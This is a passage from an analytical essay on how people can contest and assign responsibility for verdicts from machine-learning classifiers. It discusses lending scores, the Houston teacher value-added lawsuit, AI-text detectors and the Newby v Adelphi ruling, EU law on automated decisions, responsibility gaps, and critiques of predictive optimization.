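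But a person who belongs to no recognised group has nobody to compare herself with. Cardon and John-Mathews borrow an example from John Cheney-Lippold, who points out that Google doesn't need to know whether a user identifies as a man or a woman. It can estimate that her behaviour is 74% "female" and select advertisements accordingly. A lender's network might similarly group people by an unnamed mixture of shopping times, travel and phone use. If it refuses most of them, they are unlikely to discover that they have anything in common, let alone form an association. Cardon and John-Mathews say the test has lost its reference population, which makes unfairness harder to demonstrate.

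An ordinary check for discrimination has the same difficulty. *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018) notes that one person can rarely prove discrimination, but an investigator can rerun software with the sex on each file changed. This is easy with the German loan data, where sex is one of the variables. With a woman's phone and shopping records, the investigator would have to decide how a man with an otherwise identical life would have shopped and travelled, and there is no obvious answer.

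### More data as an answer to criticism

Cardon and John-Mathews connect this to Boltanski's account of power. In what he calls simple domination, those in charge keep a test and correct the faults that critics find, for example by hiding candidates' names from graders. The critics win something, but they also make the test more legitimate. In complex domination, which he also calls managerial, those in charge keep changing the test, so criticism of any one version soon becomes irrelevant.

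On this account, organisations that automate selection respond to criticism by collecting more data. A borrower complains that a points card ignored her stay in hospital, so the lender buys records that might reveal one. Another borrower says that those records misrepresent people who share a phone, so the lender buys others. Each time, the lender can claim to have responded, while its staff and suppliers gain more control over what counts as relevant. Cardon and John-Mathews argue that only experts in the new data can say what it contains, so the experts can keep reorganising the test. They also doubt that the data ever captures the world in Boltanski's sense. For example, a woman's phone may record that she was in a hospital for nine days, but not what she experienced there with her father.

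The theory could make every improvement look sinister. If a lender adds information about illness because borrowers asked for it, and its decisions become fairer, "domination" seems a harsh word. A reasonable test of whether a change corrects a problem or evades it would be whether the critics could recognise the remedy. When a ministry hides names from graders, anyone can see that the old complaint no longer applies. But a borrower who complained to a lender can't tell whether her stay in hospital counts at all once the lender has added 10,000 behavioural traces.

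Aradau and Blanke (2022), in *Algorithmic Reason*, describe a similar pattern in disputes about error. The scholar Safiya Noble found that Google's search results for "Black girls" were full of pornography, and argued that the results reflected advertising interests as well as existing racism and sexism. Google modified its algorithm and hid some of the results. In Aradau and Blanke's view, Google treated a political criticism as a technical fault. They argue that this kind of accountability makes every failure look temporary, so the system always seems worth keeping once engineers have fixed it. The change improved the search engine for its users, but it left open Noble's question of whether a company that sells advertising should decide how people see Black girls.

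Aradau and Blanke are just as sceptical of explanations, which they think companies offer mainly to win trust. They put more hope in refusal, such as that of Guo Bing, a Chinese law professor with an annual pass to the Hangzhou Safari Park. He sued when the park switched from identifying visitors by fingerprint to using facial recognition. Courts ordered the park to delete his facial data and refund his membership, but he kept appealing because he wanted them to decide whether a zoo may demand such data at all.

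Guo's argument did not depend on the system making mistakes, which makes refusal attractive where nobody can measure error. His refusal also led to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the park had to defend itself in court. But Guo could live without the safari park, whereas a mother who refuses to let a town score her childcare application will probably lose the place. She can refuse in practice only if the town has to offer another way to apply.

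### Tests that people do not know they are taking

Marres and Stark argue that testing, unlike an exam, no longer needs a set time and place or people who know they are being judged. An engineer can record what people do on a website or in a street full of sensors, change something in their surroundings and see how they react. Their example is Waze, a navigation app that collects traffic data from its users' phones. When a jam forms, Waze directs most drivers around it but sends some into it to measure how bad it is. Those drivers become test subjects without being told. Marres and Stark conclude that engineers used to run tests within society and now test society itself.

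Marres and Stark also dispute part of the theory behind Cardon and John-Mathews's argument. Boltanski and Thévenot treat a test as a trial that ends in a judgement, whereas Marres and Stark are more interested in what a test leads to, including tests by its opponents. In the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union were testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and radioactive strontium-90 from the explosions was getting into milk. A group of citizens and scientists in St. Louis responded with their own test, asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. They collected almost 15,000 in the first year and found four times as much strontium-90 in the teeth of children born in 1954 as in those of children born in 1951. The survey helped to bring about the 1963 treaty that limited nuclear testing.

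Marres and Stark think that counter-testing of this kind has become harder and that experts now dominate it. In 2014, about 270,000 people downloaded a Facebook app with a personality questionnaire. Through them, the app's creator obtained data from at least 50 million profiles, and the company Cambridge Analytica used the app to gather data for political campaigns. Journalists exposed this with help from Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a mathematician who had spent months sending Facebook formal requests for data. Facebook then restricted outside access to its data, which also disabled several tools that independent researchers had relied on. Unlike the parents in St. Louis, who needed only a tooth and an index card, Facebook users can't investigate the company without data that it controls.

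Traditional exams do not always prevent this problem. From 2014, the British Home Office revoked the visas of tens of thousands of students it accused of cheating in an English exam. Marres and Stark say the accusations came from a spurious analysis of the results by the private company that ran the exam. This analysis was in effect a second test, which the students did not know about.

### Whether criticism has weakened

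Cardon and John-Mathews call the move towards continuous tests "embryonic", a more modest claim than their theory might suggest. Online companies use such tests for advertising and recommendations, but most selection in recruitment, medicine and education still relies on files. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025) supports this with figures for France, where employers use a CV in 88% of recruitments, interview shortlisted candidates in 88%, and use tests of knowledge or intelligence in 28%. But the figures do not show how many employers use software to read the CVs.

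The middle space may survive even where firms use machine learning. On the hiring platform in *Learning about Markets from Models*, a WhatsApp chatbot sends applicants 42 questions about their behaviour and attitudes at work. The platform adds up the answers into scores for seven traits, with six questions for each. An applicant who learned her scores could dispute whether six questions can measure a trait, as candidates have been able to do with personality tests for decades. The technology therefore doesn't force a firm to abandon named qualities, and a forum can ask a firm that uses thousands of unlabelled traces why it chose to do so.

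It is also unclear whether criticism drives the change. A lender might buy phone records because they are cheap and help to predict default, and only later find them useful for answering people who dislike crude categories. Cardon and John-Mathews base their article on documents and on workshops about particular systems, including those for French childcare places and university admissions. They present it as a conceptual interpretation that needs more detailed empirical work. The article shows how organisations could justify continuous tests as an answer to criticism, but not that they adopted the tests for that reason.

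The view is strongest when learned scores replace exams or simple entitlements, such as a rule that puts single mothers first. A learned score gives a student much less to argue with than an exam script and a marking scheme. But a hiring committee that rejects her after a vague discussion may give her as little as the score does. If most selection already depends on files and impressions, many learned scores will replace judgements whose reasons were never very public.

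Cardon and John-Mathews themselves point out that critics can restore the missing categories afterwards. Researchers can find out the sex or ethnicity of the people a model has judged from another source, then compare the verdicts across groups. Cardon and John-Mathews describe this in a footnote as turning the machine test back into a form test. ProPublica's comparison of Black and white arrestees made COMPAS one of the most criticised scores in the world, although no defendant could see how it worked. A test with no categories among its inputs can therefore still have a reference population, if someone is able and allowed to collect one.

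A form test of this kind restores only part of what was lost. It can show that a lender refuses women more often than men, but not why it refused a particular woman. It is also open to the old complaint that such categories are crude. Passing the test may also prove less than it seems to. Hilliard (2025), a doctoral thesis on new hiring tools, notes that psychologists treat bias and fairness as distinct concepts, whereas in machine learning they are the same. A vendor who claims that its tool is unbiased may therefore not be answering a candidate who says that it is unfair.

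Some criticism needs no social categories. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022) proposes a way to test software that infers personality from a CV or a LinkedIn profile. An outsider can submit the same CV as a PDF and as a Word file, or submit it again later, and check whether the inferred personality changes. If it does, the software cannot be measuring personality properly, whatever group the candidate belongs to. Consistent results do not show that the software is accurate, because a stable score might still be wrong.

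Outside critics can sometimes rebuild a middle space, too. In 2017, Michal Kosinski and a colleague claimed that a neural network could predict people's sexual orientation from their photographs on dating websites. The psychologist Alexander Todorov and two researchers at Google asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they wore glasses or eyeshadow and whether they were attracted to their own sex, and compared the answers with dating photographs. According to Marres and Stark, this work showed that the network had picked up social stereotypes and the conventions of dating photographs. It took specialists to make this objection, although anyone can understand an objection about glasses and eyeshadow.

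Showing that criticism has weakened would require a direct comparison. Suppose that some French towns replaced their childcare points with a learned score this year and others did so next year. Researchers could compare how many refused parents appealed, what reasons they gave, and how often they won. They could also record how long it took anyone to show that a group was losing out, and whether the town then changed its rule in a way that parents could recognise. Cardon and John-Mathews offer no such evidence. They even say that continuous tests never manage to quieten criticism, and point to the intense debate about algorithmic discrimination. The most likely way to reconcile this with the rest of their argument is that researchers and journalists criticise these systems more than ever, while the individuals concerned have less to say about their own cases.

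A fall in complaints would not show whether the view is right, because people also stop complaining when they see no point in it. Two engineers who advise companies on detecting fake accounts, quoted by Aradau and Blanke, warn that a new user blocked by mistake will probably give up without contacting support. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving parents invented childcare decisions, some containing a deliberate mistake such as a child left out, and seeing who notices. If parents found the mistakes only with the points, the view would have the evidence it now lacks, but it would be much weaker if they found them as often with the learned score.

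## The view that people must be able to contest a verdict and someone must answer for it

A parent who spots a mistake in a childcare decision needs somebody who will hear her and can correct it. Advocates of contestability think this matters more than whether she can understand the classifier's score. They point out that courts have always decided cases without knowing the truth. If two drivers give opposite accounts of a crash that nobody else saw, a judge still has to decide who pays, and the loser may be the driver who was telling the truth. That driver still has reason to accept the judgment if he had a fair chance to put his case and can appeal.

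Courts rely partly on rules about proof to decide cases when they do not know what happened. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the case, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. In most civil cases the person who sues must show that her claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. These rules can therefore still be useful when nobody can check a classifier's verdict. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, also gives organisations a reason to be careful before they use a classifier.

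The legal scholar Danielle Citron applied this tradition to software in her 2008 article *Technological Due Process*. (Due process is the American constitutional guarantee that the state will not take a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure.) One of her examples was Colorado, where programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system. Citron wanted such systems to record the rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer. In Colorado a lawyer could settle a dispute by comparing the code with the law on benefits. A classifier that predicts who will repay a loan cannot be checked against a text in this way, so a hearing about its verdict must rely on weaker evidence.

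Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, extend the argument to private companies. American proposals for regulating AI had mostly favoured system-wide measures such as audits. Kaminski and Urban want an individual right to contest decisions as well. They sort existing schemes by how precise the rules are, and by whether the law only lays down a procedure or also gives the challenger substantive rights. The American law on disputed credit card charges, one of their cases, is very precise. A cardholder has 60 days to write to the card company, which must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and cannot collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The GDPR gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but does not spell out how.

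### What a working challenge needs

A right to contest is worth little unless the person has:

- notice of the verdict and its basis, early enough to respond;
- access to the evidence against her;
- a known standard of proof, and a rule about who must meet it;
- a reviewer who did not make the original decision and has the power to change it;
- a remedy that undoes the verdict's effects.

People disagree most about how much access to evidence is enough. Joel Walmsley tentatively argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (2020) that a person can challenge a verdict as wrong or unfair without knowing how a program reached it. Kaminski and Urban think it is pointless to contest a decision without an explanation. Which of them is right depends on what other evidence the person has. A student with six dated drafts of her essay can dispute a detector's verdict without knowing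 how the detector works. A borrower whom a lender expects to default has no comparable evidence, and without the lender's reasons she does not know which fact to dispute.

Walmsley suggests three ways to make opaque systems contestable. A person can review the program's output alongside other evidence and take responsibility for the decision, though that responsibility may be hard on a reviewer who cannot check the output either. Developers can ask users during design whether the results seem accurate and fair. Or a program can learn from challenges, as the music service Spotify learns from the songs a listener dislikes. Walmsley accepts that a court could not simply let defendants mark their own risk scores as too high.

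The comparison with Spotify has a further weakness when nobody can check the verdict. A listener knows whether she likes a song, but a reviewer who overrules a lender's program does not know whether the applicant will repay, so a program that learns from his decisions is learning his opinion. Walmsley also suggests telling the program about loans that borrowers repaid despite its predictions, but this works only if the lender sometimes lends to people the program would refuse.

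### The Houston teachers

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers partly by a value-added score, an estimate of how much a teacher improves her pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the score with a statistical model, not a classifier trained on labels, but the district used the score to sort teachers into categories and decide whom to dismiss. The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes the system in detail in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

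SAS compared the average progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate might be off by chance, to get an index. If her pupils gained 3.1 points less than average and the standard error was 1.5, her index was about −2.07, which put her in the lowest of five ratings. If they gained 2.9 points less, her index was about −1.93 and she was rated one level higher. The union's expert saw no meaningful difference between teachers just above and just below −2. But the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in three successive years between 20% and 25% of those teachers left.

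Here is how the district did on the five conditions:

| Condition | What Houston's teachers had |
|---|---|
| Notice | The district told teachers that a low score could cost them their jobs, and described the method in general terms |
| Access to the evidence | SAS kept its software secret from the teachers and from the district, which did not check the scores |
| Standard of proof | The district called the score one factor among several, but had made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract |
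| Reviewer | State law provided a hearing, but the judge did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score |
| Remedy | The district would not promptly correct a wrong score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everybody, and other teachers' scores might change |

The teachers' strongest precedent concerned two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. The controllers could not have the samples retested because they had been destroyed. An appeal court overturned the dismissals in 1982, even though the controllers had been able to question the laboratory's director. The Houston judge thought the teachers had an even better argument, because urine tests are routine, whereas experts still disputed whether value-added scores worked. The union's expert had failed to reproduce the scores, even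 with far more access to the code than any teacher. The judge did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. He wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone.

The judge called a score accurate if SAS had applied its own method correctly to the right data. He treated whether the scores measured good teaching as a separate question. The teachers lost on that question because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise tools, and the union's own expert had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effects on test results. So if SAS had published everything, a teacher could have recalculated her score, like the loan applicant with the points card, and still not have known whether she was a good teacher.

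She might have kept her job anyway. The judge let the procedural claim go to trial, and in October 2017 the district settled. According to the union's statement, which Ravitch (2017) reproduced, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The settlement is the best evidence for the view, because nobody had to establish which teachers were good to reach it. The case took three years, though, and few teachers could have brought it alone.

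### AI-text detectors

Many universities use detectors, which are classifiers that estimate from patterns in the wording whether a language model wrote an essay. Suppose that a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of those written by machine and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. As with the moles, the share of false alarms among those flagged depends heavily on how common the real cases are:

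| | 10% machine-written | 2% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written essays flagged | 800 of 1,000 | 160 of 200 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 90 of 9,000 | 98 of 9,800 |
| All flagged essays | 890 | 258 |
| Innocent share of those flagged | 10% | 38% |

In general, if p is the machine-written share, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then the innocent share is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp]

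With this detector, half of the flagged students are innocent when p is about 1.2%.

Nobody knows p, because students who use a language model have reason to hide it. The university could estimate it from the share of essays flagged, q, since p = (q − f)/(d − f), but the estimate depends heavily on f. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, reports that Turnitin, a widely used detector, claims a false positive rate of 1 to 2%. If 258 essays out of 10,000 are flagged and f is 1%, then 98 of the flagged students are innocent. If f is 2%, about 198 are innocent, or 77% of those flagged.

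A much better detector would flag far fewer honest students. Pangram claims that its latest detector wrongly flags only 0.0041% of documents, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How accurate are AI detectors in academic misconduct cases*. At that rate, it would flag fewer than one of the 9,800 honest students on average, though the rate for a particular university's students might be higher. Pangram itself tells teachers not to treat a high score as automatic proof of cheating.

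Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's detector. When explaining the decision, Davis, a vice provost, estimated that a 1% error rate would have produced almost 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 pieces of work the university ran through the detector in the autumn of 2024. His estimate treats every piece as human-written, but if 10% were machine-written, there would still be about 1,337 false flags. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had no evidence except a detector's output.

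### A student who won in court

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University in New York in 2024. He wrote an essay for a history course with help from a tutor, and his professor gave it zero. Turnitin had given the essay an AI score of 100%. The professor also thought it did not sound like Newby or any other college student, Newsday reports. Newby denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both rated it human-written. The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible anyway and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

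The professor then emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim again. Newby appealed, and the same officer denied the appeal.

In January 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email had undermined the accusation, that the officer had ignored the results from the other detectors, and that an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not a real appeal. Adelphi had also broken its own rules by not letting Newby bring an adviser.

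New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, so Marber ruled without deciding who wrote the essay or whether Turnitin's detector was accurate. But if Adelphi had let Newby bring an adviser, considered the other detectors and given the appeal to somebody else, it might still have reached the same finding, and the court would have had much less reason to interfere, even if he was innocent.

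The remedy was also incomplete. Newby's family spent over $100,000 on the case, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, and the court awarded no money. Some students have an easier route through an appeal within their university. A University of Houston-Downtown student who had received an F after being accused of using AI won such an appeal, according to Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*.

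Ali (2026) reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* that a Dubai court upheld a university's dismissal of a master's student for using AI in his thesis. The court cited fabricated references. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, and inventing one is misconduct whether a person or an AI wrote the thesis, so an accusation with such evidence no longer depends on a verdict that people cannot check.

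### Who should have to prove what

An innocent student can rarely prove that no machine helped her. Drafts and a document's version history are useful evidence, but a student could also produce them by copying from a chatbot. In an unverified Reddit account relayed by Attack of the Fanboy, a student showed a professor months of notes and drafts, and the professor replied that AI use at some stage could not be ruled out. That reply would be logically correct, but it would also be correct about nearly every honest student, so a rule that makes students prove their innocence will punish many honest ones.

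The university can do more to reduce the uncertainty than the student can. It chooses how to assess students, and can hold a supervised exam or ask a student to discuss her essay. It should therefore have to prove misconduct. Washington State now requires an accuser to have evidence besides a detector's output.

The burden of proof alone does not settle how much evidence is enough. Adelphi's code of conduct requires a finding to be more likely true than not. If 2% of essays are machine-written, a flagged student has a 62% probability of being guilty, so a university that applied this standard to the score alone would punish all 258 flagged students, 98 of them innocent. A university might instead think it nine times as bad to punish an innocent student as to let a guilty one go. Under the mole clinic's rule for choosing a threshold, it should then punish only when the probability of guilt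 exceeds 90%. The score alone would not meet that standard even if 10% of essays were machine-written, because the probability would be 89.9%.

Further evidence can help. Suppose the university asks all 258 students to discuss their essays, and 90% of the innocent students can do so convincingly but only 30% of the others can. About 10 innocent students and 112 guilty ones would fail, so the innocent share of the suspects would drop from 38% to 8%. But 48 students who had used a machine would pass, which is unfair to classmates who did their own work. If the university ignores this, honest students will complain too.

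A presumption of innocence works better for punishment than for distributing something scarce. If a lender had to prove that each applicant it refused would have defaulted, it would have to lend to almost everyone. An employer with one job and 50 applicants can't give them all the benefit of the doubt. Procedural rules can still require the employer to use correct data and consider what an applicant sends in, but they can't determine which of the 50 should get the job. Estimating a migrant's age falls between punishment and distribution. An official could treat everyone whose age is in doubt as a child, but would then sometimes house an adult with children.

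### The right to contest in European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

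The word "solely" leaves companies room to evade Article 22. The Court of Justice closed one loophole in its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, by treating a score as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise a borrower would have had no protection from either company, because the agency could deny having decided anything and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. A company may still try to avoid the article by having an employee consider each case. A European student in Newby's position would probably have to show that her professor had drawn strongly on the detector's score, and he could reply that he had also noticed the unfamiliar voice.

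Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used for credit scoring, hiring, asylum applications and several purposes in education. It applies even if a person made the final decision. Someone who thinks such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 itself does not give her a right to have the decision changed.

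The Act's duties for high-risk systems include keeping records and arranging human oversight, which would give a person more evidence for a challenge. These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. It is less clear how far people can rely on Article 86 in the meantime, since it applies only to high-risk systems, but the GDPR remains in force.

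### Who should pay

Most people never contest a decision, however good the appeal procedure is. In 2023, families of dead patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth over a program called nH Predict, which they say denied care that physicians had approved. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports the families' allegation that UnitedHealth knew the program was wrong 90% of the time and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says the program was only a guide and never made coverage decisions.

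Successful appeals reveal little about the refusals that patients did not appeal. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 patients, 100 of them appeal and 90 win. Since nobody has reviewed the other 9,900 refusals, the overall error rate could be anything from 0.9% to 99.9%. A lawsuit can reveal more, because a court can force a company to hand over its records. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, a federal court ordered UnitedHealth in March 2026 to produce policies, training materials and documents about its internal AI review board.

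The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may be nobody to hold responsible when a learning machine does harm, a problem he called the responsibility gap. He reasoned that people are usually held responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted.

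One reply is that people choose to use unpredictable machines. A man who lets a strange dog loose in a playground is plainly to blame if it bites somebody, even though he cannot predict whom it will bite. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) goes further, arguing that human intention is present at every layer of a machine-learning system, and that a gap in responsibility would open only if a system could rewrite all its own objectives independently of human intention. This is persuasive about a lender's decision to use a classifier, but a lender who intends to predict defaults does not necessarily intend to refuse a particular woman wrongly. The lender could take every reasonable precaution and still refuse her by mistake.

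*No One to Blame* (2026), which draws on interviews with people who work with AI, defends the opposite view, that some unaccountability is built into these systems. It also describes how companies shift blame through disclaimers, terms of service and design choices. Blame-shifting is easier to deal with than Matthias's problem, since a legislature can void the disclaimers. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish several responsibility gaps, including a lack of anyone to blame and a lack of anyone who must explain to the public. A lender can owe the public an explanation even when none of its staff did anything blameworthy. John Danaher has argued that some gaps are welcome because responsibility for tragic choices is a heavy burden on the people who have to make them, though this is little comfort to the person harmed.

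*(How) Does Accountability Require Understanding ML Models?* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) distinguishes who is to blame when an AI system causes harm from who must compensate the victim, two questions that this debate often conflates. The paper argues that they require different information and that answering one does not answer the other. The law already separates them in some cases. Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain kinds of harm even if nobody proves it was careless. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) warns that without such rules, people will treat the harm as an unfortunate accident and leave victims uncompensated.

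Strict liability would address much of Matthias's worry, because a victim would not need to show that anybody could have predicted the machine's behaviour. It is less useful when nobody can check the verdict, since a court that ignores fault must still determine who has been wronged. Matthias starts from a known harm and asks who is responsible for it, but a refused borrower cannot show that she would have repaid, and a flagged student may be unable to show that she wrote her essay.

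A university could compensate people without knowing which of them were innocent. Suppose a false accusation does $1,000 worth of harm and 98 of the 258 flagged students are innocent. The university could pay all 258 about $380 each, for the same $98,000 total as paying the innocent students in full. It would then bear the full cost of its false accusations and have a reason to look for a better detector. But each innocent student would receive too little, the 160 students who had used a machine would be rewarded, and someone would still have to estimate how many students were innocent. The university could avoid that estimate by making a fixed payment for every accusation that it withdraws or a court annuls. Newby would have received some money under this scheme, but an innocent student who chose a plagiarism workshop because it was less trouble than an appeal would have received nothing.

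## The view that some judgements should not be automated

Some critics think that an organisation should not use a classifier to decide what happens to people if nobody can show that it works. They place the burden of proof on the organisation rather than on the people it judges. They also think that no appeal or payment can make such use acceptable. A university that compensates students for withdrawn accusations, for example, is still accusing students on the basis of scores that it cannot show to be right.

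Drug companies already work under a similar rule. They must show that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it, and patients do not have to show that it is harmful. The rule matters even more for uncheckable verdicts, because if critics had to prove harm first, the classifiers that are hardest to test would also be the hardest to remove. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a sepsis prediction program that the American company Epic released in 2017. Epic claimed an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83, but a 2021 study found only 0.63, and Epic stopped selling that version after the news coverage that followed. The study was possible because hospitals find out which patients develop sepsis. If a border agency's age estimates were just as poor, nobody could show it, because nobody would have the true dates of birth.

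### Predicting what a person will do

Wang and colleagues object to predictive optimization, their term for when an organisation uses machine learning to predict an individual's future and then makes a decision about that individual based on the prediction. For example, a college might admit the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades. The definition excludes colleges that set a fixed minimum test score or use a program that imitates admissions officers' past decisions.

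They searched 387 articles, reports and other documents, found 47 possible examples and studied eight closely. The eight include COMPAS, the hiring platform HireVue, the lender Upstart, and a tool that helps Allegheny County in Pennsylvania decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. They raise seven objections:

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make him more likely to reoffend |
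| The program predicts a substitute for what people care about | A health program called ImpactPro predicted patients' costs in place of their medical needs, though some patients cost little because they have poor access to care |
| The training data do not match the people judged | In some places that use a bail tool called the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts detain too many people |
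| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A simple model using two facts about a defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Engineers cannot remove unequal errors between groups | Oregon withdrew a child welfare tool after critics found racial bias in the similar one in Allegheny County |
| Proper appeals use up much of the money saved | The Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of benefit fraud, often because of incorrect data, and gave them no effective way to object |
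| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to look after their own |

The first objection applies even to very accurate programs. Suppose a college can mentor 100 students, and its classifier picks 100, of whom 80 would drop out without mentoring. If 60 of those 80 are leaving because they are moving to another city, mentoring can keep at most 20. The college could instead mentor 100 students who are failing two courses. Perhaps only 50 of them would drop out without mentoring, but mentoring might keep 30. The classifier is much better at predicting who will leave, but the college still loses more students by using it.

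The third objection is the most serious for uncheckable verdicts. Upstart, for example, learns about defaults only from people who received loans. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can accurately measure a program's performance from data selected this way.

They find that all seven objections apply to all eight systems, but they have only partial or circumstantial evidence for 34 of the 56 combinations, including every objection to Velogica, a life insurance tool. They fairly blame this partly on the companies' secrecy, but the missing evidence still makes their case against the whole class weaker than readers might assume from the count of 56.

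In a 2023 draft, Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the summary of the 2024 journal version, they say its problems cause it to "fail on its own terms". In both versions, the developer has to justify the system. They offer 27 questions for this purpose, two to five for each objection, and think the project should not go ahead if the answers are unsatisfactory. The objections come from issues that any developer faces, such as what to predict, how the prediction should affect the decision, whether the data represent the people judged, and how much accuracy is enough.

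This view is a presumption against automation, which an organisation can overcome. Wang and colleagues see little harm in a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday and sends them advertisements. They ask for a stronger justification when the consequences are severe, when the person has no alternative, and when the decision imposes a burden, such as detention, rather than offering an opportunity.

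Their definition leaves out many verdicts that people cannot check. A migrant's age and the authorship of an essay are facts about the past or present, so a program that estimates them is not predicting the future. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that a blanket distinction between programs that forecast crimes and programs that detect them is too crude to settle which are morally objectionable. The distinction seems too crude here as well. A student can object that a detector's training data contained few writers like her, or that she has no practical way to appeal, even though her essay's authorship is not inherently unpredictable. The burden of proof should therefore depend much more on whether anyone can show that the program works than on whether it predicts the future.

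### Products that do not do what their makers claim

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues apply the argument to AI products in general. They think debates about fairness and explanation often assume that a product works. For instance, auditors of hiring tools usually check whether the tools select enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether they select good workers.

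Raji and colleagues reviewed 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorted their causes into a taxonomy, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reproduced. Some failures came from poor engineering, untested conditions of use or false advertising. Others occurred because the task itself was impossible. Raji and colleagues call a task conceptually impossible if the data have no plausible connection to the answer, as when a program looks for criminality in a face. They call it practically impossible if the necessary data will never exist. They put many predictive policing tools in this second group, because nobody has an accurate record of when and where crimes occur. The reported failures show that organisations often use products without checking that they work, although they cannot show how common failure is.

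One of these cases is the English exam that led the British Home Office to cancel students' visas. The testing company, ETS, used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for someone else. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office lacked the expertise to validate these results and had no expert opinion on the voice evidence when it began cancelling visas. Experts later put the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If those rates applied to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,200 of them were wrong. Of the 12,500 people who appealed against their immigration decisions, 3,600 won, though only some did so by disproving the accusation. Under the critics' rule, the Home Office would have had to narrow the range of possible error rates before cancelling any visas. It could have started by testing the software on recordings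 of known speakers.

Raji and colleagues argue that a product that doesn't work is easier to deal with than one that works unfairly, because nobody has to weigh its benefits against its harms. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. When nobody can check a program's verdicts, the Commission cannot show that a claimed accuracy of 99% is false. But American law also requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them, and a company that has never been able to test its program on the relevant people would struggle to provide one.

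### How well anyone can predict a life

The claim that social outcomes are hard to predict has been controversial, because companies can always say their data or algorithms are better than those that failed. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) tested the claim by having 160 teams try to predict life outcomes. The competition, called the Fragile Families Challenge, used a study of thousands of families who had children around 2000 in 20 large American cities. Researchers had repeatedly surveyed the parents, teachers and children, and tested the children's cognitive development.

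The teams had data from birth to age nine and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, evictions and layoffs. For grades, they could use 12,942 features and had the answers for 2,121 children. The organisers then scored the predictions on families whose answers the teams had not seen, using

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

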